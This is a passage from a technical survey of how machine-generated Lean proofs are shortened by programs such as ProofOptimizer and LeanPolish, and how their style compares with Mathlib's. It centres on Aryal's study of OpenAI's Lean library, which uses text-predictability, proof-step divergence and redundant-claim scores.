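The last column weights short and long proofs equally. Total length fell by less, about 78% on miniF2F and 45% on PutnamBench, because long proofs are harder to shorten. Seed-Prover's proof of the first IMO problem still has 20,506 tokens.

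The biggest cut that Gu and colleagues illustrate is in a 1968 Putnam problem, which asks for a proof that

22/7 − π = ∫₀¹ x⁴(1 − x)⁴ / (1 + x²) dx.

The usual solution divides the polynomials:

x⁴(1 − x)⁴ / (1 + x²) = x⁶ − 4x⁵ + 5x⁴ − 4x² + 4 − 4/(1 + x²).

The polynomial part integrates to 22/7 and the last term to −π. ProofOptimizer reduced Goedel-Prover-V2's shortest proof from 1,097 tokens to 76, a 93% cut. Both versions use the identity above, which is the main mathematical step. The long proof derives it through nested intermediate claims and proves one of them using `nlinarith` with a list of squares as hints, even though that claim is a plain polynomial identity. The short proof states the identity once, proves it with `field_simp` (which clears denominators) and `ring`, and leaves the integral to automation.

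ProofOptimizer doesn't always preserve the method of the original proof. Gu and colleagues found several cases where the shorter proof was much slower to check, usually because the model had replaced an efficient method with a brute-force one such as `interval_cases`. The split size of those shorter proofs would reflect the method ProofOptimizer used, not the prover's.

### Later programs

Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, *ImProver 2*, to rewrite proofs to improve three scores. One is the number of tactics, as before. The dependency score, an idea from Macbeth, counts the different outside lemmas that a proof names, and lower is better. The modularity score counts subproofs. To prevent padding, it includes a subproof only if the rest of the proof uses it, it doesn't restate an earlier goal, and it takes more than two steps. `card_eq` in the group theory example would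 not count, because a single tactic proves it.

On human-written theorems from research projects, the best of 16 attempts removed an average of 0.33 tactics or 0.21 named lemmas per proof, or added 0.14 subproofs, depending on the target. Before training, the same model's averages were 0.12, 0.05 and 0.003. The averages are small mainly because most proofs didn't improve. They also vary a lot by project. Rewriting for length removed 1.28 tactics per proof from HepLean, a physics library, and 0.02 from Mathlib. Ahuja and colleagues take the Mathlib figure as a sign that Mathlib's proofs are already concise.

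A better dependency score can come at the expense of other scores. One theorem in the test set is that an object belongs to a product of two sets exactly when it is a pair whose members belong to the respective sets. The human proof names two lemmas, takes the pair apart and puts it back together. ImProver 2's version splits the goal into two directions and finishes them with `simp` and `aesop`, a general search tactic. The number of named lemmas drops from two to none, but the automation rate doubles, from 2 steps in 10 to 2 in 5. The automation may still use the lemmas, and Ahuja and colleagues say that the score doesn't measure real independence from the library. They also describe all three scores as proxies that no reviewers have validated.

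In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) try to reduce proofs' length and checking time and improve their compatibility with different versions of Lean, all at once. They give an existing model advice from a database of 9,237 rewriting strategies instead of training one to do the rewriting. Starting from the same proofs as ProofOptimizer, the program cut length by 88.4% on miniF2F and 70.4% on PutnamBench. It also cut length by between 20% and 34% on four human-written research projects, so human proofs can be longer than necessary too.

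Lu and colleagues also found that proofs often named fewer dependencies after rewriting, which they take as evidence of real logical simplification. That may be right in many cases, but the product-set example shows that names can also disappear in another way. Shorter proofs weren't always faster to check. When the program selected strategies only for relevance, miniF2F proofs took on average about twice as long to check as their originals, because a few became many times slower. Selecting strategies for speed instead cut checking time by 30% on average.

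*LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026) does some of this shortening without a language model. It tries to replace each tactic that finishes a goal with a shorter one from a fixed list of fifteen, and it deletes facts that the proof never uses. One pass removed 19.7% of the tokens from Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs, and repeating the process until nothing changed removed 27.5%. Bourigault doesn't claim that the shortened proofs are more readable.

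LeanPolish has a rule that automation may not replace a tactic in which the author named a lemma, unless it replaces a whole block. Bourigault trained a language model on LeanPolish's edits and then let it edit proofs without enforcing the rule. On one set of proofs, 526 of the 753 edits that used tactics from the menu broke the rule, commonly by replacing an explicit term with automation. So the automation rate of an edited proof depends partly on whether the editor was built with such a rule.

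Other programs reorganise proofs without making brevity the main aim, such as *Proof-Refactor* (2026), which breaks generated proofs into modules.

### Can unedited proofs be compared?

These programs can greatly change a proof's length, declarative score, dependency score and automation rate, sometimes without changing its argument. It's unclear how often the argument stays the same. Ahuja and colleagues call any two correct proofs of a theorem "semantically equivalent", so their tests don't need to check whether the argument changed. Still, the examples show that a published proof's score reflects the last edit as much as the prover. If developers run ProofOptimizer on their prover's proofs before release, those proofs will look terse next to the proofs of an identical prover whose developers don't.

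The obvious reply is to compare provers before anyone edits their output. Differences in raw proofs can be large, and they do reflect something about the systems that wrote them. Bourigault's figures for how much one pass of LeanPolish can remove are an example:

| Source | Tokens removed |
|---|---|
| Mathlib | 0.27% |
| Aristotle, IMO 2025 | 0.3–0.5% |
| AxiomProver, Putnam 2025 | 1.3% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, Putnam 2025 | 2.6% |
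| Goedel-Prover-V2, training problems | 5.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, PutnamBench | 6.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, miniF2F | 19.7% |

By this measure, proofs from Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, look nearly as tidy as Mathlib's. Aristotle may write tidy proofs, or Harmonic may have cleaned them up before officially releasing them as competition solutions. The table also shows how much the choice of problems affects the score. Goedel-Prover-V2's figures for different problems differ by more than the gap between AxiomProver and Seed-Prover.

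Researchers can't treat a set of proofs as unedited without knowing what happened after the prover finished. *AXLE* (2026) describes a set of Lean tools, including one that deletes unused tactics and `have` steps and another that repairs drafts that don't compile. Developers could easily regard using either as routine tidying and not mention it. Repair can make proofs much longer. When Gu and colleagues had Goedel-Prover-V2 fix failed attempts at shortening, most of the repaired proofs were longer than the originals.

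Readers would also need to know how the developers chose the published proof. A prover may find dozens of proofs of the same theorem, and publishing the shortest gives a different impression from publishing the first. Readers would need to know the instructions too, since a general-purpose model may add `have` steps only because it was told to write readable Lean.

Even a complete record of these steps would not include editing done during training. The prover in *NanoProof* (2026) learns from its own proofs after the training process removes redundant tactics from them. In one representative run, this simplified 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic. Gu and colleagues trained a model on ProofOptimizer's shortened proofs and found that it solved about 2% more of miniF2F than one trained on the originals, which gives developers a reason to train on shortened proofs. A prover trained this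 way might write concise proofs without later editing. The conciseness would then be a real property of the prover, though learned from a pruning program rather than from human mathematicians.

Another option is to run the same editor over both collections and report the scores before and after. If a gap between a prover and Mathlib disappears once the editor removes unused facts, the gap was mostly a difference in tidiness. LeanPolish suits this better than a language model because its rules are fixed, but its results still aren't perfectly repeatable. It stops running slow tactics after a time limit, so it finds fewer edits on a busy computer. On the same 19 PutnamBench proofs, the original run removed 6.1% of the tokens, and a rerun on a less busy machine removed 11.9%.

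## OpenAI's Lean proofs compared with Mathlib in wording and kinds of step

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a large collection of new mathematical results, many with Lean proofs, and announced it in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the results. Two weeks later Aryal compared the Lean proofs with Mathlib using two scores, one for the wording of the source files and one for the kinds of step in the proof terms.

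### The collections

OpenAI's repository contains 524 projects and 26 million lines of Lean, roughly eleven times as many as Mathlib. That was too much to compile on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, so Aryal drew 97 projects at random. One stalled for more than 45 minutes, which left 96 projects with about 36,000 theorems. The text score needs no compilation, so it covers all 524 projects.

| Collection | Written by | Proofs with at least 10 steps |
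|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | hundreds of contributors | 143,448 |
| Carleson and sphere eversion projects | people | 3,195 |
| OpenAI sample | an OpenAI model | 25,928 |
| Sphere packing | Gauss, a system from the company Math Inc. | 3,553 |
| Putnam 2025 | AxiomProver | 353 |
| IMO 2025 | Aristotle | 29 |

The Carleson project formalises a theorem about Fourier series, and the sphere eversion project proves that one can turn a sphere inside out. Their authors wanted to prove one particular result, as OpenAI's model did, and weren't building a general library. So a feature that these projects share with OpenAI's proofs probably isn't a sign of machine authorship. (The sphere packing collection may not be purely machine-written either. The title of its repository credits Gauss with completing the work.)

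Aryal compiled everything against the version of Mathlib that OpenAI used, and dropped theorems that failed to compile or contained `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean sometimes splits a long proof into several auxiliary theorems, and Aryal's program rejoins them so that each proof counts once. The unit of comparison is the project, since theorems in the same project share authors and habits. Mathlib counts as 1,193 projects.

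Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote all the software for the study under Aryal's direction. Aryal warns that an agent makes it easy to keep altering the code, and that even a minor difference in how a program cleans the files can affect the results. Whenever part of the process changed, Aryal reran it on every collection, and the study reports the results that changed.

### Predictability as naturalness

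The idea behind the text score comes from software engineering. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) called code natural because people produce it at work, under the same sorts of constraint that make everyday speech repetitive. They conjectured that code would therefore be predictable too. For instance, after `for(i=0;i<10`, a programmer almost always types `;i++)`. They tested the conjecture with n-gram models, which estimate the probability of each token from the few tokens before it by counting how often each sequence occurs in the training text.

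The cost of a text is its average surprise per token,

H = −(1/n) · Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | the tokens before aᵢ),

where n is now the number of tokens in the text. A token to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 costs ten. Each extra bit in the average means that the typical token is half as likely.

For English, cross-entropy fell from about 10 bits to just under 8 as the model took more context into account. It was much lower for ten Java projects, in some cases under 2 bits. To test whether Java's simple grammar explained this, Hindle and colleagues trained a model on each project and tested it on the nine others. Cross-entropy was always lower when the model was trained on another part of the same project, so each project has regularities of its own, such as its vocabulary and its usual ways of calling functions. A model trained only on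 Mathlib should therefore predict almost any other Lean project less well than it predicts Mathlib, whoever wrote the project.

Hellendoorn and colleagues brought the method to proofs in 2018. Adding a cache, which lets the model learn from the file it is reading, lowered cross-entropy from 3.52 to 2.28 bits for Coq and from 2.49 to 1.28 for the HOL Light traces. A cache that stored only single tokens lowered the figure for the traces only to 2.41, so the repetition is mostly in whole sequences of tokens. They suggested that a proof editor could warn users when a proof starts to look unnatural, because buggy code also tends to be less predictable.

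*On the Naturalness of Proofs* partly motivated *Deep Generation of Coq Lemma Names Using Elaborated Terms* (2020), which describes a neural network that suggests names for Coq lemmas. The network can use Coq's internal representation of a lemma, which contains a lot of information about what to call it.

Some evidence suggests that people prefer predictable code. In *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019), Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues rewrote pieces of code without changing their meaning and used a language model to score how predictable each version was. The versions programmers had originally written tended to be more predictable, and people recruited online also preferred the more predictable versions. This supports using predictability to measure familiarity, at least for ordinary code. But the scores can only measure familiarity with the model's training text, and a reader who knows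 other mathematics, or another Lean library, will find different things familiar.

### The text score

Aryal trained a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from the previous four, on Mathlib's source code. The program first removes comments and splits names into the pieces that Mathlib builds them from, so that `Nat.le_succ_of_le` becomes Nat, le, succ, of, le. The model can then assign a fairly high probability to a new name made from familiar pieces. It spells out unfamiliar pieces one character at a time, which gives them a low probability. It counts long numerals separately, because otherwise a few proofs full of computed numbers would dominate the score of a whole project.

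A model trained on all of Mathlib would have an unfairly low prediction error on it, so Aryal divided Mathlib's projects into five groups and scored each group with a model trained on the other four.

| Source | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| Mathlib, held out from training | 5.15 |
| Human research code written to be added to Mathlib | 5.15 |
| Other human research code | 6.67 |
| OpenAI | 7.00 |

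The typical token therefore has a probability of about 1 in 36 in Mathlib and 1 in 128 in OpenAI's library. A random sample of text from OpenAI's library takes more bits per token than one from Mathlib 94% of the time. Different subject matter doesn't explain this, because the median OpenAI project takes more bits per token than the median Mathlib project in all 17 areas of mathematics where each library has at least three projects. A typical OpenAI project takes 1.53 more bits per token than Mathlib projects in its own area.

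Most of the gap between OpenAI's text and Mathlib isn't specific to AI, though. Human research code scores 1.52 bits higher than Mathlib, which is 82% of the 1.85-bit gap. (For the text score, this group also includes projects on Fermat's Last Theorem and on a conjecture in additive combinatorics.) OpenAI's text scores only 0.33 bits higher than human research code, with an AUC of 0.74. The parts of the human projects that were intended for Mathlib score the same as Mathlib. Only two projects had such parts, but this result is what one would expect if people can follow Mathlib's conventions but do so only when they need to. Aryal concludes that the score measures how closely a text follows Mathlib's conventions.

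Names account for 76% of the gap between OpenAI and Mathlib, and syntax for only 0.28 bits, so a script that only renamed hypotheses could change the score. But the names in a proof include those of the library lemmas it cites, and citing an unusual lemma also adds bits. Some of the 76% may therefore come from which lemmas the proofs use, so the figure is best treated as a rough upper limit on how much of the gap renaming could remove.

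A larger study of ordinary software shows that names can hide a difference in structure. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 functions that people had written in Python, Java or C and had language models write each one again from its description. They trained one n-gram model on the human code and one on each language model's code, then tested each on other code from the same source. In Python, ChatGPT's code averaged 5.26 bits per token and human code 5.06, which made ChatGPT's code look slightly less predictable. They then replaced every name and literal value with a placeholder for its role, such as "function" or "parameter". ChatGPT's code now averaged about 0.82 bits per token and human code 0.95. After this replacement, human code was the least predictable in all three languages.

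The code in that study consists of short functions, not proofs, and came from older and smaller models than OpenAI's, so the numbers may not carry over to Lean. The method would work in Lean, and it would be more useful there if one replaced only the names that a proof's author invents and kept the names of Mathlib's lemmas. This would separate naming habits from the choice of lemmas.

Improta and colleagues also found that models trained on human code predicted AI code fairly well, while models trained on AI code predicted human code badly. Aryal tested only one direction, with a model trained on Mathlib and tested on OpenAI's text. That text was hard to predict, which could mean that its wording is unusually varied, or that it consistently follows conventions that aren't Mathlib's. Training a model on part of OpenAI's library and testing it on the rest would help to tell these apart, since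 such a model would predict consistent wording well.

### From proof terms to gestures

To compare proofs apart from their wording, Aryal used proof terms. A proof term is a tree in which each node is one step, such as using a lemma or introducing an assumption, and the branches below a node are the subproofs that step needs. Most of the detail at a node is specific to the theorem, so a direct comparison of trees from two collections that prove different theorems would find almost nothing in common.

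Aryal therefore reduces each node to what the study calls a gesture, in three ways:

- it erases the names of hypotheses;
- it cuts every type down to its main connective, so that any equation becomes "=" and any implication becomes "→";
- it labels each hypothesis by whether the proof uses it never, once, or more than once.

Take the step in the earlier example that combines a ≤ b and b ≤ c to get a ≤ c. It becomes

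Nat.le_trans(≤, ≤) ⇒ ≤,

and so does every other use of that lemma, whatever the numbers are. The two versions of that proof still differ, because the extra function in the longer one remains, with a label showing that it uses its hypothesis once.

Removing the names also removes a lot of information. Aryal concedes that two proofs with the same gestures may be about entirely different things. This is a serious loss for the question of absorbed human reasoning, because gestures describe the small moves in a proof much better than its main idea. Both proofs of Cantor's theorem, for example, depend on choosing the right set, and gestures would record little about which set a proof chose.

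A project's gesture mix is the proportion of its steps that each gesture makes up. Aryal keeps the 300 most common gestures, so each project becomes a point in 300-dimensional space and each collection becomes a cloud of points. Every project has equal weight, regardless of size. To compare two clouds, Aryal approximates each by a normal distribution and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

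The one-dimensional case shows how this works. Choose units in which Mathlib's projects have mean 0 and variance 1. If another collection has mean m and variance v, its divergence from Mathlib is

½ (v + m² − 1 − ln v) / ln 2 bits.

This is zero when m = 0 and v = 1, and it grows if the other collection is off-centre or has a different spread. A shift of one standard deviation with the same spread adds 0.7 bits, and a shift of two adds 2.9. With many gestures, the total is a sum over separate directions, which Aryal calls eigenproofs. Each eigenproof is a particular combination of gestures.

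### Why 280 bits needs a baseline

OpenAI's gesture mix is 280 bits from Mathlib's. Even a random part of Mathlib differs from the rest, so for comparison Aryal drew ten random sets of 96 Mathlib projects and measured each set's distance from the remaining projects. The distance was typically 49 bits and at most 58.

The baseline is this high partly because 96 points aren't many for estimating the shape of a cloud in 300 dimensions. Small accidental differences turn up in many directions, and the divergence adds them up. The baseline depends on the number of projects, so one can't compare raw bits between collections of different sizes.

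Aryal reports that OpenAI's library diverges from Mathlib 5.8 times as much, in bits, as the random sets do. The gap is far too large to be chance. But the ratio exaggerates the difference, because the divergence grows with the square of a shift. If the clouds differed only in their centres, the shift would be about 2.4 times as large.

The four largest directions contribute a quarter of the 280 bits. For each direction, the last three columns below give the share of theorems that score more than two standard deviations above Mathlib's mean.

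| Direction | Bits | Mathlib | OpenAI | Human research code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer arithmetic inside chains of equations | 23.6 | 0.7% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Rewriting inside expressions that introduce a variable | 17.5 | 0.2% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| Finishing by evaluating numerals | 15.5 | 0.6% | 8.4% | 11.2% |
| Normalising, then finishing | 13.5 | 0.9% | 13.5% | 12.8% |

Only the first habit, calling `omega` to prove an equation in the middle of a chain of equations, is unique to OpenAI's library. The last three appear about as often in human research code, so they don't indicate that a machine wrote the proof. When Aryal split the data in half at random, both halves gave nearly the same first direction (correlation 0.95).

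Some simpler counts from the proof terms point the same way. The median project has 18.5 steps per theorem in Mathlib, 27.0 in OpenAI's library and 29.0 in human research code. The share of hypotheses that go unused is 8%, 12% and 14%. On both counts the human research code is further from Mathlib than OpenAI's proofs are. (OpenAI's proofs do stand out for how many intermediate claims they make, which is the subject of the next section.)

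### How much of the difference comes from tools

Mathlib recently moved from `omega` to `lia`, while OpenAI's library still uses `omega`. Aryal used this difference to test how sensitive the step score is. The divergence is 280 bits when the two tactics count as the same kind of step and 316 bits when they are counted separately. The extra 36 bits, about three quarters of the baseline, reflect only Mathlib's change of tactic. Aryal knew about this change and corrected for it, but smaller changes of the same kind could easily go unnoticed.

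Certificates matter more. They make up 32% of the gestures in OpenAI's proofs and 9% of those in Mathlib's, mainly because OpenAI's proofs call automation more often. Aryal collapsed each certificate into a single step that records only which tactic the proof called, kept any facts the proof's author had passed to the tactic, and reran the whole comparison. Tactics such as `rw` and `simp` also leave long chains of rewriting steps in the proof term, so Aryal collapsed those as well in a further run, then removed both kinds of material altogether in a last one.

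| What the comparison includes | OpenAI to Mathlib (bits) | Baseline (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 280 | 49 | 5.8 |
| Certificates collapsed | 182 | 49 | 3.7 |
| Certificates and rewriting collapsed | 191 | 56 | 3.4 |
| Only the author's own steps | 220 | 56 | 3.9 |

About a third of the original divergence came from tools. Removing more material brings the number back up, from 182 to 220 bits. This is possible because each run picks its own 300 most common gestures, so the later rows aren't what remains after subtracting something from the first. The ratios are safer to compare, and they stay between 3.4 and 3.9. No random set of Mathlib projects exceeded 68 bits in any of these runs.

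This is the best evidence in the study that OpenAI's proofs differ from Mathlib's in more than their tools. The difference also remained when Aryal removed a different kind of clutter by excluding proofs with any intermediate claim that doesn't make the proof shorter. The divergence was then 308 bits, 4.6 times the baseline of 67.

However, the same check changed the list of directions. The `omega` habit fell from first place to fifth because it mostly came from claims like `have h : a = b := by omega` that the proof uses only once. The overall gap is fairly stable, but the description of what it consists of depends on which proofs one includes.

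The check also overturned a result about predictability. Aryal had trained a model on Mathlib's proof terms to predict each gesture from the one above it in the tree, and OpenAI's proofs and Mathlib's both averaged 3.27 bits of surprise per step. On the restricted set, OpenAI's averaged 3.37 bits and Mathlib's 3.13. The unnecessary claims are easy to predict, so they had been lowering OpenAI's average. A score based on surprise alone would therefore have favored OpenAI's proofs for their padding.

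The difference in length depends more on automation. Among proofs of at least ten steps, the AUC for steps per theorem between OpenAI and Mathlib is 0.87. It falls to 0.73 among proofs that call no automation. Aryal attributes most of the extra length to automation, but 0.73 is still well above 0.5, so OpenAI's proofs seem to be somewhat longer even without it. The AUC for unused hypotheses only rises from 0.75 to 0.77.

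### Human research code at the level of chance

Human research code is at 1.8 times its own baseline. When Aryal collapses the certificates, it falls to 1.1 times, within the range of random sets of Mathlib projects. This could suggest, but does not establish, that people write like Mathlib once the effect of their tools is removed, and that OpenAI's model doesn't.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the human group contains only 11 compiled projects, from two research efforts. Aryal says that this makes its baseline large and its results uncertain. The ratio divides by this baseline noise, so the human code would have a lower ratio even if it differed from Mathlib exactly as much as OpenAI's does. Computing the ratio for random sets of 11 OpenAI projects would show how much of the contrast is due to sample size.

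The sphere packing collection is another reason for caution. Aryal ranks its gestures as the closest to human code of any AI collection, at 1.4 times its baseline. That may be because of its size, its subject, or any human code in it. Gauss may also write differently from OpenAI's model, in which case the 280 bits describe only OpenAI's model and not AI provers in general.

### Subject matter and lost proofs

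Unlike the text score, the step score doesn't compare proofs within the same area of mathematics, so differences in subject matter could affect it a lot. Once only the author's own steps are left, the direction that most separates OpenAI from Mathlib is chains of inequality lemmas, which get from one ≤ to another or from < to ≤. Such chains are common in analysis but rare in much of algebra. Aryal accepts that this direction may reflect subject matter rather than style.

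Some of the remaining factor of 3.4 to 3.9 may well come from differences in the mathematics, since earlier work on Mathlib found that both the use of tactics and the number of intermediate claims vary widely between areas. Nobody knows how much, because a comparison within areas would need more compiled projects. If the 96 projects were spread evenly over the 17 areas used for the text score, each area would have five or six, too few to estimate the spread of 300 gestures. Compiling the rest of OpenAI's library would make this comparison possible, but requires a larger computer.

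Moving proofs to another version of Lean causes a separate problem. Aryal used Lean 4.34.1, while the three smaller AI collections date from versions 4.20 to 4.28. Some of their theorems no longer compile:

| Collection | Theorems lost |
|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 67% |
| Sphere packing | 20% |
| Putnam 2025 | 11% |
| Carleson | 4.5% (222 of 4,898) |

The IMO collection is affected most, with only 29 proofs of at least ten steps remaining. Its results reflect the selection of the remaining proofs more than Aristotle's style of writing.

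The main comparison avoids most of this because Aryal compiled both sides against the version of Mathlib that OpenAI used. The method of compiling doesn't seem to matter much either. To save time, Aryal loaded the files of OpenAI's projects one after another into a shared environment, where notation from one file can leak into the next. When Aryal also compiled nine projects in the normal way, 97.2% of their theorems had identical gestures, and the divergence changed only from 280.4 to 280.5 bits.

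Aryal published the code, so others can repeat the measurement on the same versions. Repeating it against a later Mathlib would be a different test, because some of OpenAI's longer proofs would probably stop compiling and Mathlib's contributors would have revised more of their own. Either change could alter the score even if no one wrote a new proof.

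## Whether the intermediate claims in OpenAI's proofs shorten them

To avoid relying on Mathlib as the standard, Aryal scores each proof in the second half of the study against other versions of the same proof, and asks whether its intermediate claims make it shorter. OpenAI's proofs have plenty of claims to test. The median project states 1.20 of them per 100 steps of proof term, compared with 0.36 in Mathlib and 0.64 in human research code. (Asher and Pellegrino also found more claims in several AI-generated libraries than in human-written ones.)

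### Proofs without lemmas

Logicians call the use of an intermediate claim a cut. Someone proves a claim A, then proves the theorem with A as an extra assumption. In Lean, `have` does this. Eliminating the cut means deleting the claim and pasting its proof wherever the argument used it. Doing this to the earlier proof of a ≤ c + 1 gives the one-line version. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1935 that one can eliminate every cut in the standard systems of logic, so lemmas are never strictly necessary.

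They can save a lot of space, though. Aryal calls a claim dead if the proof never uses it, linear if the proof uses it once, and shared if the proof uses it more than once. Removing a dead claim deletes its proof, and removing a linear claim just moves its proof somewhere else. Removing a shared claim copies its proof, and the copies multiply when claims build on each other. Here is a shortened version of an example from *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers* (2026):

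```lean
example (A B : Prop) (hA : A) (f : A → B) : (B ∧ B) ∧ (B ∧ B) := by
  have hB : B := f hA
  have hBB : B ∧ B := ⟨hB, hB⟩
  exact ⟨hBB, hBB⟩
```

Without the two claims, the proof is `⟨⟨f hA, f hA⟩, ⟨f hA, f hA⟩⟩`. In the original example, a chain of seven implications takes the place of `f`, so the version with claims applies 7 implications and the version without them applies 28. Each further pairing adds one line to the version with claims and doubles the version without them. After ten pairings, the version without claims contains 1,024 copies of the chain.

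Removing cuts can far more than double a proof's size. Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov showed around 1980 that the size of a proof without cuts can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials in the size of the original. In *Don't eliminate cut*, Boolos (1984) gave an inference in first-order logic that can be derived in a few pages with lemmas, but every derivation of it in a standard system without cuts is too long to write down in the physical universe. He concluded that "sustained ordinary reasoning" is impossible in such a system, even though it proves the same theorems.

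Heck (2022), in *Explosion and Cut Required*, quotes a similar example from the logician Harvey Friedman. If a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of 2^2^2^2^2^2^2^2, evaluated from the right. Friedman estimates that a full proof with lemmas takes about ten pages, and says that one without them would not fit into the solar system. The obvious proof without lemmas goes up one number at a time, and even a tower of five 2s is a number with 19,729 digits.

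### When a claim pays for its name

Aryal measures the size of a proof term by the number of nodes in its tree, and computes three sizes for each proof:

- W, the size of the proof as written;
- F, its size with every claim eliminated;
- B, its size with the best selection of the author's claims, which keeps those that save space and eliminates the others.

Three scores, all in bits, compare these sizes:

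cut compression κ = log₂(F/W)

compressibility χ = log₂(F/B)

redundancy ρ = log₂(W/B)

Cut compression is therefore κ = χ − ρ, where compressibility, χ, is the amount that the author's claims could save, and redundancy, ρ, is the amount that useless claims add back. One bit of cut compression means that, without the claims, each written step would appear twice on average. If κ is negative, the proof is larger with its claims than without them.

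To find B, the program needs a rule for when to keep a claim. Suppose the claim's own proof has size s and the argument uses the claim u times. Keeping the claim takes s nodes for its proof, u nodes for the references to it, and one more to introduce it. Eliminating it takes u copies of size s. The claim therefore saves space when us > s + u + 1, or

(u − 1)s > u + 1.

A subproof of size 10 that the argument uses three times takes 14 nodes with a name and 30 without, so naming it shortens the proof. If the argument uses it only once, it takes 12 nodes with a name and 10 without. Naming a linear claim, which is used once, never shortens the proof, whatever the claim's size, because the left side of the rule is zero. Naming a claim used twice shortens the proof if the claim's own proof has at least four nodes.

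Now take a proof that contains both of these claims and 20 other nodes.

| Version | Nodes |
|---|---|
| As written, with both claims (W) | 20 + 14 + 12 = 46 |
| With neither claim (F) | 20 + 30 + 10 = 60 |
| With only the claim used three times (B) | 20 + 14 + 10 = 44 |

The compressibility is log₂(60/44) = 0.447 bits. The useless claim adds only two nodes, so the redundancy is log₂(46/44) = 0.064 bits, which leaves a cut compression of 0.383 bits.

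Some Mathlib proofs consist of hundreds of nested claims, and eliminating them would make the proof between 2³⁰⁰ and 2⁴⁵⁰ times larger. Aryal's program computes F without building these larger versions. It stores each distinct piece once and counts how many times the piece would occur, which gives the exact size. A single proof of this kind would dominate any ratio of total sizes, as it did in the first version of Aryal's analysis, so the study now computes the bits for each proof and averages them.

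### Claims that save nothing

These are the results for proofs of at least ten steps:

| Collection | Proofs with a claim | Claims used more than once | Mean redundancy (bits) | Proofs larger with their claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 17% | 25% | 0.015 | 13% |
| Human research code | 33% | 22% | 0.028 | 26% |
| OpenAI | 47% | 16% | 0.071 | 40% |
| Sphere packing | 54% | 9% | 0.188 | 50% |
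| Putnam 2025 | 73% | 10% | 0.174 | 67% |
| IMO 2025 | 69% | 12% | 0.159 | 55% |

A random OpenAI project has higher redundancy than a random Mathlib project 95% of the time, and than a random human research project 85% of the time. Almost all of OpenAI's redundancy comes from claims that the proof uses exactly once. Among proofs that call no automation, the AUC against Mathlib is still 0.94, so automation isn't the cause. Among those same proofs, OpenAI's compressibility is about the same as Mathlib's (AUC 0.55, p = 0.14), so the extra claims don't shorten the proofs further.

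Intermediate claims make 40% of OpenAI's proofs larger, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. Most of this gap exists because OpenAI's proofs contain claims more often, while 83% of Mathlib's proofs have none and so can't be larger because of them. Among proofs that do contain a claim, about 85% of OpenAI's and about 76% of Mathlib's are larger with their claims, so claims usually don't shorten proofs written by people either.

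The redundancy is also small. At 0.071 bits, a typical OpenAI proof is about 5% larger than it needs to be, given the claims its author chose. The excess is about 1% for Mathlib and about 14% for sphere packing. No collection comes close to Boolos's example, because sharing could halve the size of at most 2.3% of the proofs in any of them.

### Repetition that nobody named

Redundancy depends only on the claims that the author stated. A proof can also repeat the same subproof several times without naming it. Aryal looks for these missed opportunities by eliminating every claim and searching what remains for identical subproofs. The program then names each repeated subproof that pays for its name, which gives a further size, G. The realised share of a collection is

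Σ log₂(F/B) / Σ log₂(F/G),

where each sum runs over all its proofs. The top is what the author's claims save at their best, so useless claims don't lower the share. The bottom is what one could save by naming repetitions wherever they occur.

Suppose another author rewrites the 46-node proof above, naming only the fact needed once and proving the other fact from scratch each of the three times it is needed. The proof now has 62 nodes, two more than with no claims, and its realised share is zero because the author named the wrong fact.

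| Collection | Available saving (bits per proof) | Realised share | Realised share, no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 0.039 | 73% | 86% |
| Human research code | 0.105 | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI | 0.115 | 31% | 55% |
| Sphere packing | 0.162 | 14% | 33% |
| Putnam 2025 | 0.186 | 30% | – |
| IMO 2025 | 0.173 | 33% | – |

The last column is the fairer comparison because certificates contain a lot of repetition, and no author can name a subproof inside one. OpenAI's proofs call automation 21% of the time and Mathlib's 4%, so certificates lower OpenAI's share more than Mathlib's. Mathlib's worst misses have a similar cause. For example, one proof shows that the Cartan matrix of E₈, an 8 × 8 matrix, has determinant 1. It has 561,653 nodes without claims, and the author's claims save nothing. Naming the repeated subproofs would cut it to 21,052 nodes, but a tactic produced the repetition,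 which isn't visible in the source file.

The gap remains even without automation, but a random OpenAI project still has a higher realised share than a random Mathlib project 36% of the time. Longer proofs might be harder to organise, so Aryal also compared proofs of similar size. Mathlib had the higher share in every size group from 30 nodes up.

The comparison with human research code is more telling than the one with Mathlib. OpenAI's claims actually save slightly more per proof than Mathlib's do, 0.035 bits against 0.029. Its share is lower because its proofs contain about three times as much repetition to save. Human research code has nearly as much available as OpenAI's proofs, and realises about twice the share. (The small size of the human group is again a reason for caution.)

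G isn't necessarily the smallest possible size, so the true shares may be lower. Aryal also computes an upper limit on the saving by counting names as having zero size. Mathlib's share of that limit is 29% and OpenAI's is 12%. Mathlib's share is about 2.4 times OpenAI's in both calculations, so the choice of limit doesn't explain the gap.

The amount of repetition in a proof depends only on its version without claims, so rearranging the claims cannot change it. The collections are fairly similar in this respect, differing by a factor of at most about 1.6 among proofs of the same size with at least 100 nodes. OpenAI's proofs differ from the others mainly in which pieces have names, and a program could change that without changing the argument. By pasting in every claim used once and naming each subproof that repeats often enough, it would bring both the redundancy and the realised share close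 to their best values. Later editing can therefore change these scores as easily as it can change length, so they are weak evidence about how a prover reasons.

### Lemmas outside the proof

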